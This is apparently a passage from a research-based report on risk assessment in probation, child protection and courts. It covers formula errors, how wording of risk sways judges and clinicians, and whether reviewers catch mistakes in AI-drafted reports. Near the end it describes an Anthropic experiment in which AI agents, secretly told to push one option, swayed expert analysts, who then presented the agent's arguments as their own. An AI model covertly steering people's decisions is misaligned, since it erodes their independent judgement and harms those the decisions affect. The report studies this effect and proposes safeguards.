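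The labels also differed between tools. STATIC-99R's "high" begins at a 19.6% chance of sexual reoffending, whereas OxRec's begins at 50% for general and 30% for violent reoffending. Officers saw only the band from STATIC-99R, not the percentage, so one who was used to OxRec could easily have read "high" as a much greater risk than STATIC-99R's developers meant. A lower threshold for sexual offences may well be sensible, but anyone reading the rating needs to know about it.

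A tool can predict so poorly that an agency abandons it. Illinois's child welfare department bought a system called Rapid Safety Feedback, which originated in child protection work in Florida. The *Chicago Tribune* reported in December 2017 that the system had given more than 4,100 children a 90% or greater probability of death or injury. It had put 369 of them, all under nine, at 100%. If those probabilities had been calibrated, at least 3,690 of the 4,100 would have died or been injured. The system also failed to flag some children who died. The department's director, Beverly Walker, concluded that it was not predicting the bad cases, and the department stopped using it.

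Private companies ran the system, but staff could find this failure without seeing the formula because they could see that the numbers were impossible. The problem would have been much harder to notice in a narrative. If a language model had described those 4,100 children as being "at serious risk of significant harm", each report would have read like an ordinary child protection report, with no 100% figure to raise suspicion.

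It is also harder to examine whether a language model suits the people it assesses. The Dutch inspectors could identify the country, the years and the number of prisoners in the data used to build OxRec, so they could tell whom it might not suit. A general language model learns from an enormous amount of text, and no agency can identify the population behind its judgments about who is dangerous. An agency can find out whether the model suits Dutch suspects or children in Illinois only by testing it on them.

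Risk tools can also drift, meaning they lose accuracy as conditions change. A formula drifts because it stays the same while policing, drug use or housing changes. With a language model, the system itself can also change, when the supplier updates the model or someone at the agency edits the prompt. Suppose the share of people rated "high" rises from 20% to 30% between March and April. An analyst using OxRec would know that its weights had not changed, and would look for a change in the caseload or in how officers answer the questions. If the ratings came from a language model, the analyst would first have to check whether the model or prompt had changed.

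### What investigators can rerun

In every case where the tool used a formula, outsiders could check its results later. In 2025, the Dutch inspectors ran software from 2018 on every possible input and counted how often it assigned the wrong risk band. ProPublica's journalists compared old scores with later charges. Neither group needed the officials involved to remember or explain what they had done, because the same answers always produce the same score.

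Even with a fixed formula, this works only for the part that the formula did. Van Bruggen told parliament that it was impossible to establish whether the faulty scores had led officers to give different advice, let alone whether courts had decided differently, because nobody can reconstruct the human judgement afterwards. This seems right, and it is a serious loss. People may have gone to prison because of a swapped formula, and the state can't identify them. If officers had recorded their own ratings before seeing OxRec's, the service could at least have counted how often they changed their minds.

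When a language model drafts an assessment and an officer edits it, the model's part could be as hard to reconstruct as the officer's judgement. The signed text alone is not enough. To rerun the process, an investigator would need the documents, the prompt, the version of the model and its settings, and would have to run the model many times. Mr A would need the first three to contest his rating. To compare the results with what happened, the investigator would also need the model's original draft and the officer's final version.

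Keeping all this mostly depends on storage and privacy rules, except for the model itself. If a supplier retires a version, the agency can't run it again, however good its records are. Someone could still check each statement in the saved drafts against the file and count the errors. But they couldn't tell whether a different address would have changed the rating unless somebody had tested that while the model was available.

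The child protection case in Victoria illustrates what happens without such records. The regulator never saw the prompts, so senior staff had to search 796 cases for American spelling and gushing descriptions. They identified 100 cases in which someone might have used ChatGPT. The Dutch inspectors, by contrast, had the code and a published formula, and could state the size of the error for each of 2.9 million combinations of answers.

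## How do judges and professionals read text compared with scores?

A judge and a probation officer can interpret the same accurate sentence differently, and different wording might change either one's decision. Psychologists have tested this since the 1990s by giving readers a case and varying how it expresses the risk. People wrote the text in these experiments, but the results matter for AI drafting because a model generates the wording of a risk statement unless a template fixes it.

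### One risk, several wordings

Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to read summaries of patients hospitalized with mental disorders and judge how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of discharge. The questionnaire went to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law, and 409 replied.

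Clinicians saw a patient as much more dangerous when they read his risk as a frequency than when they read it as a percentage. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues, 2005) reports that 41% of clinicians refused to discharge "Mr. Jones" when they read that 20 out of every 100 patients like him would commit a violent act. When they read that patients like him had a 20% chance of doing so, 21% refused. These clinicians assessed violence professionally, and both statements gave the same risk, yet the change in wording nearly doubled the refusals, and no reviewer would call it an error.

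Readers seem to respond differently to percentages and frequencies because they picture different things. In follow-up studies, a percentage made them think of one person who was unlikely to hurt anyone, while a frequency made them think of violent patients, such as "some guy going crazy and killing someone".

If frequencies make readers more cautious by creating mental pictures, a vivid description of the violence should do the same. In *Communicating Violence Risk*, Monahan and colleagues (2002) tested this with 226 clinical psychologists interested in forensic work. Vivid descriptions and frequencies both led to more cautious decisions, but only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities. This suggests that experience may not protect readers from the effect, although an effect found in only one subgroup is less certain than one found in the whole sample.

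"He punched her twice in the face" conveys the severity of Mr A's assault, which "a physical altercation occurred" hides. But it may also make a reader think another assault is more likely, even though it gives little evidence about that. There is no neutral wording, so an agency that lets a model choose between the two sentences lets it influence the decision.

The problem remains when professionals give a number, because the answer form also affects the number they choose. Clinicians gave lower probabilities when the form let them make finer distinctions between small probabilities, and teaching them how to make such judgements did not remove the effect.

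Judges may react differently from clinicians. In *Communicating violence risk: judicial decision making in involuntary civil commitments*, 403 American judges each read one of ten versions of an involuntary commitment case. The versions differed in the level of risk and in whether the message was a description, a plan for managing the risk, or a prediction given as a band, a percentage or a frequency. Judges ruled more strictly after a prediction than after a description or a plan, but the study found no difference between the forms of prediction. With about 80 judges per format, it would probably have detected an effect as large as the one among clinicians, but could easily have missed a smaller one. Only 18% of the judges who received the survey completed it.

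### What readers take "high risk" to mean

The judges in that study rated bands as the most useful kind of prediction. Professionals also tend to prefer words. In an early survey of 55 psychiatrists and psychologists, only one reported giving numerical probabilities. This preference matters more because people don't all agree on what the words mean.

McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023), in *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, gave 309 American court and probation staff a short account of Michael, a 15-year-old facing his first charge, for simple assault. About 80% were probation officers and 15% were judges or magistrates. Each account labelled Michael's risk low, moderate, high or very high, and the reader estimated the chance that he would commit another crime within a year. Later, each reader made the same estimate for an unspecified young person at each risk level.

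| Label | Average estimate for Michael | Average estimate for any young person with that label |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17% | 18% |
| Moderate | 37% | 37% |
| High | 51% | 61% |
| Very high | 53–55% | 73% |

The average estimates rose with the label, but individual readers differed widely. Their estimates for Michael ranged from 0% to 50% when his label was "low", and from 0% to about 90% when it was "high" or "very high". A judge who takes "low" to mean 50% has more reason to lock Michael up than one who takes "high" to mean 30%.

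Readers also discounted the strongest label when they knew something about the boy. They thought a typical "very high" young person had a 73% chance of reoffending but gave Michael less than 55%, probably because a first arrest for a minor assault didn't look like very high risk to them. The comparison is rough, since each reader saw only one label for Michael. Most tools already count previous arrests, so readers who lowered the estimate because he had none were probably counting the same fact twice. A narrative that accompanies a score could easily encourage this, because it usually describes many of the facts that went into the score.

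Of the roughly 530 participants, 123 failed or skipped a question about which risk level they had just read, and the researchers excluded them. Many may have been rushing through an unpaid survey, but probation officers and judges also rush at work. Among the rest, the risk label did not directly predict how likely they said they were to send Michael to a residential facility after he tested positive for marijuana. Their own estimates of his risk did, though weakly. Readers who estimated his risk ten percentage points higher rated their likelihood of sending him away about two points higher.

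Hilton, Carter and colleagues (2008), in *Does Using Nonnumerical Terms to Describe Risk Aid Violence Risk Communication*, found that 60 forensic clinicians also disagreed about what verbal risk terms mean. The words they chose to describe one group of violent offenders depended on which other group they compared it with. An officer who has just read three files about dangerous men may therefore describe Mr A more mildly than one who has just read three about shoplifters.

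In *The case against categorical risk estimates*, Scurich (2018) makes the more basic objection that anyone who decides where "high" begins is also deciding how many people it is acceptable to detain needlessly to prevent one offence, which is a value judgement, not a scientific finding. Fixed definitions at least make that decision visible. In the United States, the Council of State Governments' Justice Center has proposed five standard levels for all tools. Hogan (2020), in *Critical considerations in the development and interpretation of common risk language*, questions whether one system can suit both general and specialist kinds of offending. A reader can look up the threshold for a statistical tool's "high", even if it differs between tools, as it did in the Netherlands, but "a real possibility" in a model's draft has no threshold. The model might write "some likelihood" instead in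 its next draft from the same file.

### Does a number correct a misleading story?

Irrelevant details can strongly affect how dangerous someone seems. *'He seems odd'* (2021) tested this with 427 American adults recruited online. They imagined that they were jurors considering whether the state should confine "John Smith", a man finishing a prison sentence for rape, because he might offend again. Half read that he had been a bank manager, had volunteered at a homeless shelter and had played the organ in church. The other half read that he had worked briefly as a janitor, played online games and struck a neighbour as odd. None of these facts predicts sexual reoffending, and his criminal record was the same in both versions.

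Jurors assessing the organist put his risk at 41% on average, and those assessing the janitor put his at 55%. Both groups then read the man's result on STATIC-99R, the sexual-offence risk tool that the Dutch probation service also used. The result placed him at medium risk, with a reoffending rate of 7.0% to 8.8% over five years. The average estimates fell to 23% for the organist and 28% for the janitor, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

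Seeing the number clearly made participants' estimates more realistic. Before reading anything about Smith, they guessed that 66% of people convicted of a sexual offence would commit another, when the observed figure is between 5% and 15%. Even after seeing the number, they put the risk at about three times the stated rate. It is less certain whether the number also removed the bias. The estimate for the janitor was 35% higher than the estimate for the organist before participants saw the number and still 20% higher afterwards, and any gap in percentage points tends to shrink when both estimates fall towards zero. No comparison group gave a second estimate without seeing the number.

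Describing risk without a number can raise people's estimates of it. In *Communicating violence risk during testimony* (Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues, 2019), 155 former jurors heard an expert's evidence in one of six formats. Their estimates were highest when the expert said only "medium risk" or only described the interventions the defendant needed. Presumably a long list of precautions makes a person seem dangerous, whoever wrote it. But Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, a research summary for practitioners, notes that describing the same interventions did not raise estimates when the expert also gave a number and a risk band.

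In a companion study, *Does the Format of the Message Affect What Is Heard* (Batastini, Hoeffner and colleagues, 2019), 103 former jurors estimated the risk at between about 40% and 62%, depending on the format. The expert had put it at 17% within seven years and 31% within ten. Jurors who heard numbers gave the lowest estimates, but these were still higher than the expert's.

*'He seems odd'* reviews a separate experiment that compared ways of reporting the same STATIC-99R score to 211 prospective jurors. Jurors who were told that a man was "high risk" rated him as much more dangerous than jurors who were told that 31.2% of men with his score were rearrested for a sexual offence within five years. The standardised difference was 0.68, a medium to large effect. The wording made no significant difference when the man was low-risk. An agency that wants to avoid alarming readers therefore has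 most to gain from adding numbers to its "high risk" assessments.

Better estimates don't necessarily lead to different decisions. In the study of 155 former jurors, the format had no detectable effect on their views about sentencing or release. Hilton and colleagues found that adding words such as "high risk" to a numerical probability did not change clinicians' hypothetical decisions. But the earlier *Communicating Violence Risk Information to Forensic Decisionmakers* (Hilton, Harris and colleagues, 2005) found that clinicians distinguished best between higher-risk and lower-risk offenders when they had a short statement of the probability.

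### Clinical opinion against statistical evidence

Older research suggested that jurors preferred a clinician's opinion to statistical evidence. The review *'He seems odd'* reports that jurors in real commitment cases seem to consider experts who use statistical tools more accurate, but tend to give the results little weight. People who dislike effortful thinking may be especially drawn to clinical testimony, and encouraging jurors to think analytically makes statistical testimony more persuasive.

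Part of this apparent neglect may come from how researchers designed the experiments. In one simulated trial from 2012, the expert testified that he had used two statistical tools but never gave their estimates, so jurors had no numbers to weigh. Many experiments also presented the evidence through a live or filmed expert, so their results may reflect how much jurors liked the expert. At least one other experiment found little support for the idea that clinical opinion is more influential.

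Readers may judge the evidence by whether it supports what they want to do. In *The Effect of Adjusted Actuarial Risk Assessment on Mock-Jurors' Decisions*, Scurich and Krauss (2013) gave mock jurors a statistical estimate of a man's risk that an expert had adjusted using clinical judgement. Jurors were more likely to commit the man if the expert had raised the estimate, but no less likely if the expert had lowered it, even though the expert gave no reason for either adjustment. Jurors who had decided to commit him thought highly of the assessment when it indicated high risk and poorly of it when it indicated low risk, although its substance was the same.

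If officials read assessments in this way, errors in AI-written text will not cancel out. Suppose a model overstates the risk in ten reports and understates it in ten others. Officials could make more restrictive decisions because of the overstatements and largely ignore the understatements. This extrapolates from mock jurors in sexual-offence cases, where people are probably more fearful than in most probation work.

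### What judges do with scores in practice

Judges often depart from risk scores in practice. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a statistical risk score when setting bail, and recommended release without cash bail for people at low or moderate risk. The economist and law professor Megan Stevenson found that releases increased only slightly and that judges gradually returned to their earlier habits. The Intercept (2020), a news outlet, reported that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores or penalised them for ignoring a score.

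The economist Alex Albright found in 2019 that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the recommendation for Black defendants rated moderate risk than for white defendants with the same rating. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges treated "moderate" as low risk if the defendant was white and as a sign of higher risk if the defendant was Black. Judges in these courts would have made unequal bail decisions even if the tool had scored both groups accurately.

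The survey about Michael found no such pattern. Readers estimated a slightly higher chance of reoffending when Michael was white (41%) than when he was Black (36%), and his race did not significantly change how their estimates affected placement. People answering a survey may be more careful about race than judges with a full list of bail hearings. A study that uses a hypothetical case might therefore miss the same problem in how officials read AI-written narratives.

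Overriding a score isn't always a mistake. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac studied the use of risk scores in felony sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges were lenient towards young defendants, who tend to have high scores. Youth increases the chance of reoffending, but many people think it makes a person less blameworthy. Neither the score nor an accurate narrative about risk could settle which consideration should prevail.

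The study with the strongest design took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers randomly decided whether a judge would see a pretrial risk score in each case. Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. In a later analysis of the trial, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that replacing the judge with the score, or with a language model, would have produced worse decisions. One county's results may not apply elsewhere, but they suggest that a tool with a good AUC may not improve the decisions it informs.

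Lay people handle scores no better. Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict whether defendants would reoffend or miss court. People who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they could not judge how accurate they or the score had been. The score also tended to raise their predictions of risk for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants.

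Professionals who follow a score closely also follow its mistakes. Dutch probation officers departed from OxRec in only 22% of cases during years when its formulas were the wrong way round.

Judges can also use a score to justify a decision they already favour. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews in four large American criminal courts, found that judges in pretrial hearings cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. Heavy caseloads and public scrutiny made this useful to them. A narrative gives judges more material for this, because they can quote the paragraph about Mr A's convictions and ignore the one about his job.

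### Does a narrative tell the court anything different?

Prose reports may not give the court a fuller picture of the person, though this is one argument for using them. Coulter, Forkan and colleagues (2023), in *Culture, Strengths, and Risk*, used software to count words in 63 pre-sentence reports on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in Victoria, Australia. About half the reports went to the mainstream County Court and the rest to its Koori division, where Elders or other respected community members take part in sentencing.

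The researchers drew up lists of words about risk (such as "violence" and "breach"), positive factors ("support", "relationship") and culture ("healing", "elders"). On average, 60% of the listed words in a report were about risk. Reports for either court contained an average of only 1.2 words from the culture list, even though report writers knew which court would read them.

The 60% figure depends partly on the length of the researchers' word lists, which had 73 risk words, 25 positive words and 17 words about culture. After the researchers adjusted for list length, the share of positive words rose to 58% to 59% and the share of risk words fell to 34% to 37%. Reports used more risk words overall, but a typical positive word on the list appeared more often than a typical risk word. The researchers suggest that their risk list may be longer because the criminal justice system emphasizes risk.

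Counting words is also a crude way to measure what a report means. For example, "he has no family support" contains a positive word, and "he has stopped using drugs" contains a risk word. The finding about culture is more robust, because a report that never mentions culture is very unlikely to discuss it at length.

In the mainstream court, reports that included results from a risk tool had a larger share of risk words (67%) than those without them (55%). The tool's vocabulary may have spread into the narrative, but most reports with tool results were also longer and more detailed, which could explain some of the difference. If the vocabulary did spread, a judge who reads "medium risk" and then two pages about criminal attitudes and drug use may think the narrative confirms the score, even though it mostly repeats it.

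A language model could make this repetition worse. If the prompt includes the score, or the agency supplies old reports as examples, the draft will probably use the same vocabulary and leave out the same subjects. Instructing the model to include a section on culture and community, for example, could help, but only if someone has asked the person about those subjects.

### Why a fluent account persuades

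Reasons can make an estimate more persuasive without making it more accurate. In an American experiment with people eligible for jury service, participants who considered themselves bad with numbers were more likely to act on a statistical estimate when they saw six of the risk factors behind it instead of three. The other participants did not show this effect. A narrative about Mr A always lists factors, and a model can list as many as the template allows.

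Experiments with AI systems on other tasks have found similar results. In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted a language model's answers more when the explanations were longer, even though the longer explanations did not make the answers more accurate. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was right. Readers therefore seem to treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of quality. Length may once have been a reasonable sign that an officer had spent time on a case, but a model can write a long assessment as easily as a short one.

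Evidence is also more persuasive when it is arranged as a story. In the 1980s Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie gave mock jurors the same evidence in different orders, and found that jurors favoured the side whose evidence followed the order of events. In a well-ordered account, Mr A assaulted her, moved out, found steady work and has attended his appointments. The account omits the Sunday visit, but the reader has no reason to ask what else happened. A form with an unanswered question about recent contact would at least show that something was missing.

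Vivid details can also lead readers to neglect the base rate. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean from a bowl. Many chose a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 over one with 1 in 10. They knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance with more red beans. Slovic and colleagues also report that people's reactions to an emotionally powerful outcome can be fairly insensitive to whether its probability is 1% or 99%. A judge reading about a strangling may similarly pay little attention to a statement that most men with this record do not reoffend.

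When people see a figure, they start from it and adjust too little, which is known as anchoring. This helps when the figure is good, as it did for John Smith's jurors, but does harm when the figure is wrong or measures something other than the risk in question. If Mr A's assessment puts "26%", his chance of committing any offence, beside a paragraph about his former partner, a judge could easily read it as the chance that he will assault her.

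How strongly these effects apply to AI-written risk assessments must be inferred, because the studies of jurors and clinicians used human-written text and the experiments on AI explanations did not involve judges or caseworkers deciding cases. Officials will most likely disagree about what "high risk" means in an AI-written assessment, because they disagree about the phrase no matter who writes it. They may also trust a fluent AI-written assessment more than they should, though this is less certain. Some may trust it less if they know that a model wrote it.

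### What only the prose can give

Courts have good reasons to want a narrative as well as a score. Only the narrative describes who might be harmed and what would prevent it, and the court may be able to order those measures. A score of 26% doesn't help the court choose between a no-contact condition, a drug programme and doing nothing.

The survey of 403 judges supports giving judges descriptions and management plans, which they considered as useful as predictions. They ruled less strictly after reading this material, possibly because a plan gives the judge an alternative to detention. The former jurors who read only about interventions overestimated the risk, but they were estimating a probability, whereas the judges were making a ruling. A judge may think a person is quite dangerous and still prefer supervision to confinement if the plan seems adequate.

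The evidence therefore favours combining a narrative with a number, as Batastini and colleagues recommend for expert testimony, but the number needs an explanation. For Mr A, if the reoffending rate for everyone on probation were 30%, the assessment could say:

> Of people with similar records, 26% commit some new offence within two years, compared with 30% of everyone on probation. The 26% figure already accounts for his two convictions. It does not measure the risk to his former partner or reflect his move out of the home and his recent visit to it.

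This paragraph tells a judge what the number predicts, how it compares with the base rate and which facts the formula already includes. It also makes clear that the risk to his former partner remains a matter of judgement. A language model could easily write such a paragraph, but only if the agency supplies the base rate and the list of facts in the formula, and the record includes the Sunday visit.

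## Does review by the responsible professional catch the errors?

If a draft leaves out Mr A's Sunday visit, the assessment will mention it only if someone notices the omission. Nearly every agency has the professional responsible for the case read the AI's text, correct it and sign it. A supervisor often approves the signed version. The officer may notice that the visit is missing from the note, having heard Mr A mention it, but the supervisor usually has only the note, which looks complete.

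### What experienced supervisors notice

Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, and colleagues asked 92 police supervisors to rate reports from a randomised trial. The supervisors were all sergeants or above and had been responsible for approving reports for an average of 21.8 years. They gave 354 ratings to 80 reports. Officers had written 20 of the reports with Draft One, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group. The experiment was triple-blind, so the supervisors did not know which ones.

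The reviewers rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate (p = 0.038, so a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4 times in 100 if there were no real difference). The estimated effect would move a typical report from the 50th percentile of perceived accuracy to about the 36th. Overall quality ratings did not differ reliably. The reviewers were no better than chance at guessing which reports involved AI (AUC 0.50), and they approved about 22% of the reports in each group.

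That approval rate is low, so these supervisors weren't approving reports automatically. But their doubts about accuracy didn't make them reject AI-assisted reports more often. They also rated those reports as less complete, as one would expect from a tool that works only from a transcript and can't describe what the officer saw. A low rating protects nobody if the supervisor approves the report anyway, so the ACLU is too generous in taking the ratings as a sign that experienced managers aren't misled by polished AI prose.

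If every report received about the same number of ratings, only about 89 of the 354 ratings were of AI-assisted reports, so the true approval rates could easily differ by ten percentage points in either direction. The accuracy result is also fairly weak, because the researchers compared six aspects of quality. Six independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value of 0.038 or lower about 21% of the time by chance. AI-assisted reports did worse on all six, but a reviewer who dislikes a report probably marks it down on everything. The experiment provides no evidence that the tool improves reports and moderate evidence that it makes them less accurate.

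The police report experiment doesn't show what share of errors supervisors catch in risk assessments. Its reviewers rated how accurate a report seemed rather than counting its errors against a recording. A police report also mostly describes one incident, whereas an assessment of Mr A covers years of his life and makes a judgement about his future, which a supervisor would probably find harder to check. Newer models should make fewer mistakes than the one in this experiment, but that does not make supervisors better at finding the mistakes that remain.

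Supervisors who know about the tool may see it more favourably. In *Writing at the speed of hype*, Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025) surveyed officers and supervisors in a police department after a trial of AI report writing. The supervisors perceived noticeable improvements in quality and completeness, but the blind reviewers found no improvement in either. An agency that asks its managers about the drafts' quality may therefore learn mostly what the managers expected.

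### Does checking use up the time saved?

*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of whether Draft One saves time. The trial assigned 42 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to use it and 43 to write reports as usual. They wrote 755 reports, and the department's records system logged when they opened and submitted each one. Axon's publicity had quoted an officer who put the time saved at 82%.

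The trial found no significant time saving. The main estimate was a reduction of 30 minutes per report, with a 95% confidence interval from 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost. This estimate is nearly useless by itself because a few reports had extremely long recorded times. When the researchers dropped the longest 5%, AI-assisted reports took about three minutes longer than the usual 47, with an interval from four minutes faster to ten minutes slower. That rules out a saving close to 82%, or 39 minutes. The same paper also compared officers before and after the tool arrived, using 6,084 reports from a full year, and again found no significant saving.

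Checking probably used up some of the time that officers saved on drafting, though the researchers didn't time it separately. WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* describes a tool that produces drafts quickly but leaves officers to verify and correct them. According to the digital rights group EFF, the deputy police chief in Anchorage, Alaska, said the tool saved no time there because officers had to read the draft carefully and add whatever they had seen but not said aloud. Adams and colleagues also suggest other reasons. Many officers already used templates, and much of the work on a report is entering data about people and property, which Draft One doesn't do.

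Probation and social care report large savings, but these figures rest mostly on assumptions and on what staff say. Police research gives good reason to distrust such figures. In the survey by Boehme and colleagues, 48% of the officers who had used the tool said it saved them time, although the trial had found no saving. In the Just Science podcast episode *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Adams attributed this to officers badly wanting the tool to work, and advised chiefs to expect enthusiastic staff but no time saved.

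AI drafting could still save time in probation, because a supervision note involves less data entry than a police report, so drafting is a larger share of the work. Medicine may offer the closest measured comparison. The ACLU article cites a 2026 study by Rotenstein and colleagues in which AI note-takers saved clinicians about 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled patient time, well short of the ten minutes per meeting that the Ministry of Justice assumes. The article also cites a study in which a different AI tool added 18.5 minutes per incident.

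A forty-minute meeting contains perhaps 6,000 words, which take about 25 minutes to read. Even if the tool does save ten minutes, an officer who checked the note against the whole transcript would spend more time than that. The tool therefore saves time only if officers check most of the note from memory. That may work well enough ten minutes after the meeting, but much less well when an officer approves the week's notes on Friday afternoon.

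### Why people miss what the tool misses

Reading the draft can change the reviewer's memory. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained false details. The false details made their memory of the incident worse and changed how they saw it, especially if they identified strongly with the police. An officer who was present might remember an incident better than these participants, who had only read about it. But if Mr A's officer reads in the draft that Mr A "has had no contact with his former partner", the officer may come to remember the meeting that way.

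Another problem is automation bias, which can occur even when the correct information is on the screen. Skitka's *Automation* describes a NASA-funded experiment in which 80 students performed a simplified flight task. They had to track a target, watch gauges and respond to 100 events. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail but the gauges were always right.

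The aid did not announce six of the events. Students without an aid caught 97% of them, and students with one caught 59%. On six other events, the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed it 65% of the time. Overrating the aid does not explain this, because the students guessed on average that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%.

The aid's silent failures resemble omissions in a draft, and its wrong recommendations resemble unsupported statements. If the experiment is a fair guide, an officer who would have written down the Sunday visit unprompted could easily miss its omission from a draft. But students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. AI drafting could similarly improve records on average while introducing mistakes that are unusually hard to catch.

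Professionals make the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that nearly all the pilots in a flight simulator shut down an engine in response to a false fire warning. Afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were also likely to "remember" confirming signals that had never appeared. So it is hard to rely on social workers' confidence that they catch the errors in their own notes. Great skill does not necessarily help either. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 mammogram readers in which the six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid, though six is a very small group.

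Many judgements about risk, unlike readings of cockpit gauges, have no single right answer. The 2026 Anthropic experiment with expert analysts, mentioned earlier, is more informative about these judgements. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 50 experienced analysts used an AI agent to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. They made four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. The researchers had secretly instructed each agent to argue for one option, picked at random, without misrepresenting the data. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

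Both options were defensible, so the 86% figure is not an error rate. The researchers deliberately gave the agents strong preferences, so the effect should be smaller in ordinary use. The effect on the final recommendation was also weaker. When the agent favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended this, compared with 36% when it didn't. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that the effect on the overall recommendation was not statistically significant at the usual threshold in the main statistical model (p = 0.069).

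The analysts' explanations are more worrying for case decisions. Of the 50, 77% reused the agent's arguments to justify their choices, and only 15% said where the arguments came from. Just over half of those who answered a closing questionnaire thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. An officer could absorb a draft's assessment of Mr A in the same way and then sincerely defend it in court as a professional opinion.

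### How many errors get signed?

Even fairly good review lets many errors through when the number of reports is large. Suppose an agency produces 10,000 AI-drafted reports and 5%, or 500, contain a material error. Reviewers who catch 60% of the errors will still sign 200 faulty reports, and at a catch rate of 30% they will sign 350. Both catch rates are assumptions, although the higher one is close to what the students in the flight task achieved when the aid gave no alert.

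An average catch rate can also hide which errors survive. If reviewers are much better at spotting false statements than missing facts, the 500 errors might divide like this:

| Kind of error | In the drafts | Caught | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statement | 300 | 240 (80%) | 60 |
| Omission | 200 | 60 (30%) | 140 |
| Total | 500 | 300 (60%) | 200 |

Omissions make up 40% of the errors in the drafts but 70% in the signed reports. A log of officers' corrections would mostly show false statements they had fixed, so an agency that relied on it might wrongly conclude that omissions were rare.

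Better models make fewer errors but may also make reviewers less careful. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, warned in Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* that officers may check the first few drafts closely, then stop reading carefully after dozens of accurate ones. This is his opinion and was not measured, but it seems likely. If 5% of drafts contain errors, an officer has a 36% chance of seeing 20 sound drafts in a row. If 1% do, the chance is 82%.

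Less careful review does not necessarily cancel out the improvement. If a new model halved the error rate to 2.5% and the catch rate fell from 60% to 30%, reviewers would sign 175 faulty reports instead of 200. They would sign more than before only if the catch rate fell below 20%. If the remaining errors are no more serious, improving the drafts may therefore do more good than urging officers to concentrate.

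### Ways to strengthen review

The simplest remedy is for officers to form their own judgement before they read the model's draft. Mr A's officer could write down a rating and the three facts that matter most, then open the draft. If the Sunday visit is on the list but missing from the draft, the omission is easy to see. On the podcast, Adams similarly recommended that police officers start with their own notes or outline, have the model turn these into prose, and then edit every sentence.

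People often change their minds even after stating a view. In the Anthropic experiment, analysts who had already stated a preference switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. The researchers nevertheless suggest asking for the expert's opinion first and having the agent present the case for both options. If the agency kept the first rating, a manager could at least ask an officer why they changed it from "high" to "medium" 20 minutes later.

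Another remedy is to link each statement in the draft to the passage it came from. This makes false statements much quicker to check and supports the more thorough method of checking an assessment claim by claim. But links don't help reviewers find facts the draft omits, and they only help with false statements if reviewers use them. In the flight task, students followed the aid's bad advice about two-thirds of the time even though the correct gauges were on the same screen.

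There is better evidence for making people look at the source. Spearing and colleagues tested two safeguards, actively monitoring the report for errors and watching the body-camera footage, and found both largely effective at reducing the harm from false details. Officers can't replay every meeting, so an agency might require them to check the recording only for the passages that bear most on the risk, such as any mention of Mr A's former partner.

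Draft One can plant deliberate errors for officers to find, and these are sometimes absurd. WXYZ reports that in a demonstration in Warren, Michigan, the draft claimed that a suspect had "a convincing alibi involving a time loop". An error like this stops an officer from signing without opening the report, but it is a poor test of careful reading, because someone who skims will spot a time loop and may still miss "no threats" changed to "threats". Officers might even come to treat finding the absurd error as the whole check. Plausible planted errors would be a harder test and would let the agency estimate what share of errors its officers catch, but the software would have to remove any missed ones before the report was passed on.

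Protected checking time deals with the workload itself. *What do I not know?* (2026), an article on AI and risk assessment in criminal justice, describes practitioners' critical thinking and professional curiosity as already constrained by structural, relational and emotional pressures. Ten extra minutes on each of 10,000 reports would take about 1,670 hours. If this raised the catch rate from 30% to 60%, reviewers would catch 150 more errors, or one for about every 11 hours of extra checking. That seems worthwhile if a typical error could keep someone in prison or leave a child in danger. But it would use up the whole ten minutes that the ministry assumes Justice Transcribe saves, so an agency that bought the tool to save time would find it hard to adopt.

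Reviewers with time and goodwill may still miss omissions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced the number of wrong prompts they followed, but not the number of events they missed. The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable of their own accord double-checked more and made fewer errors, though they may simply have been more careful people. Imposed accountability, which is closer to a compulsory signature, had no significant effect on the pilots' performance.

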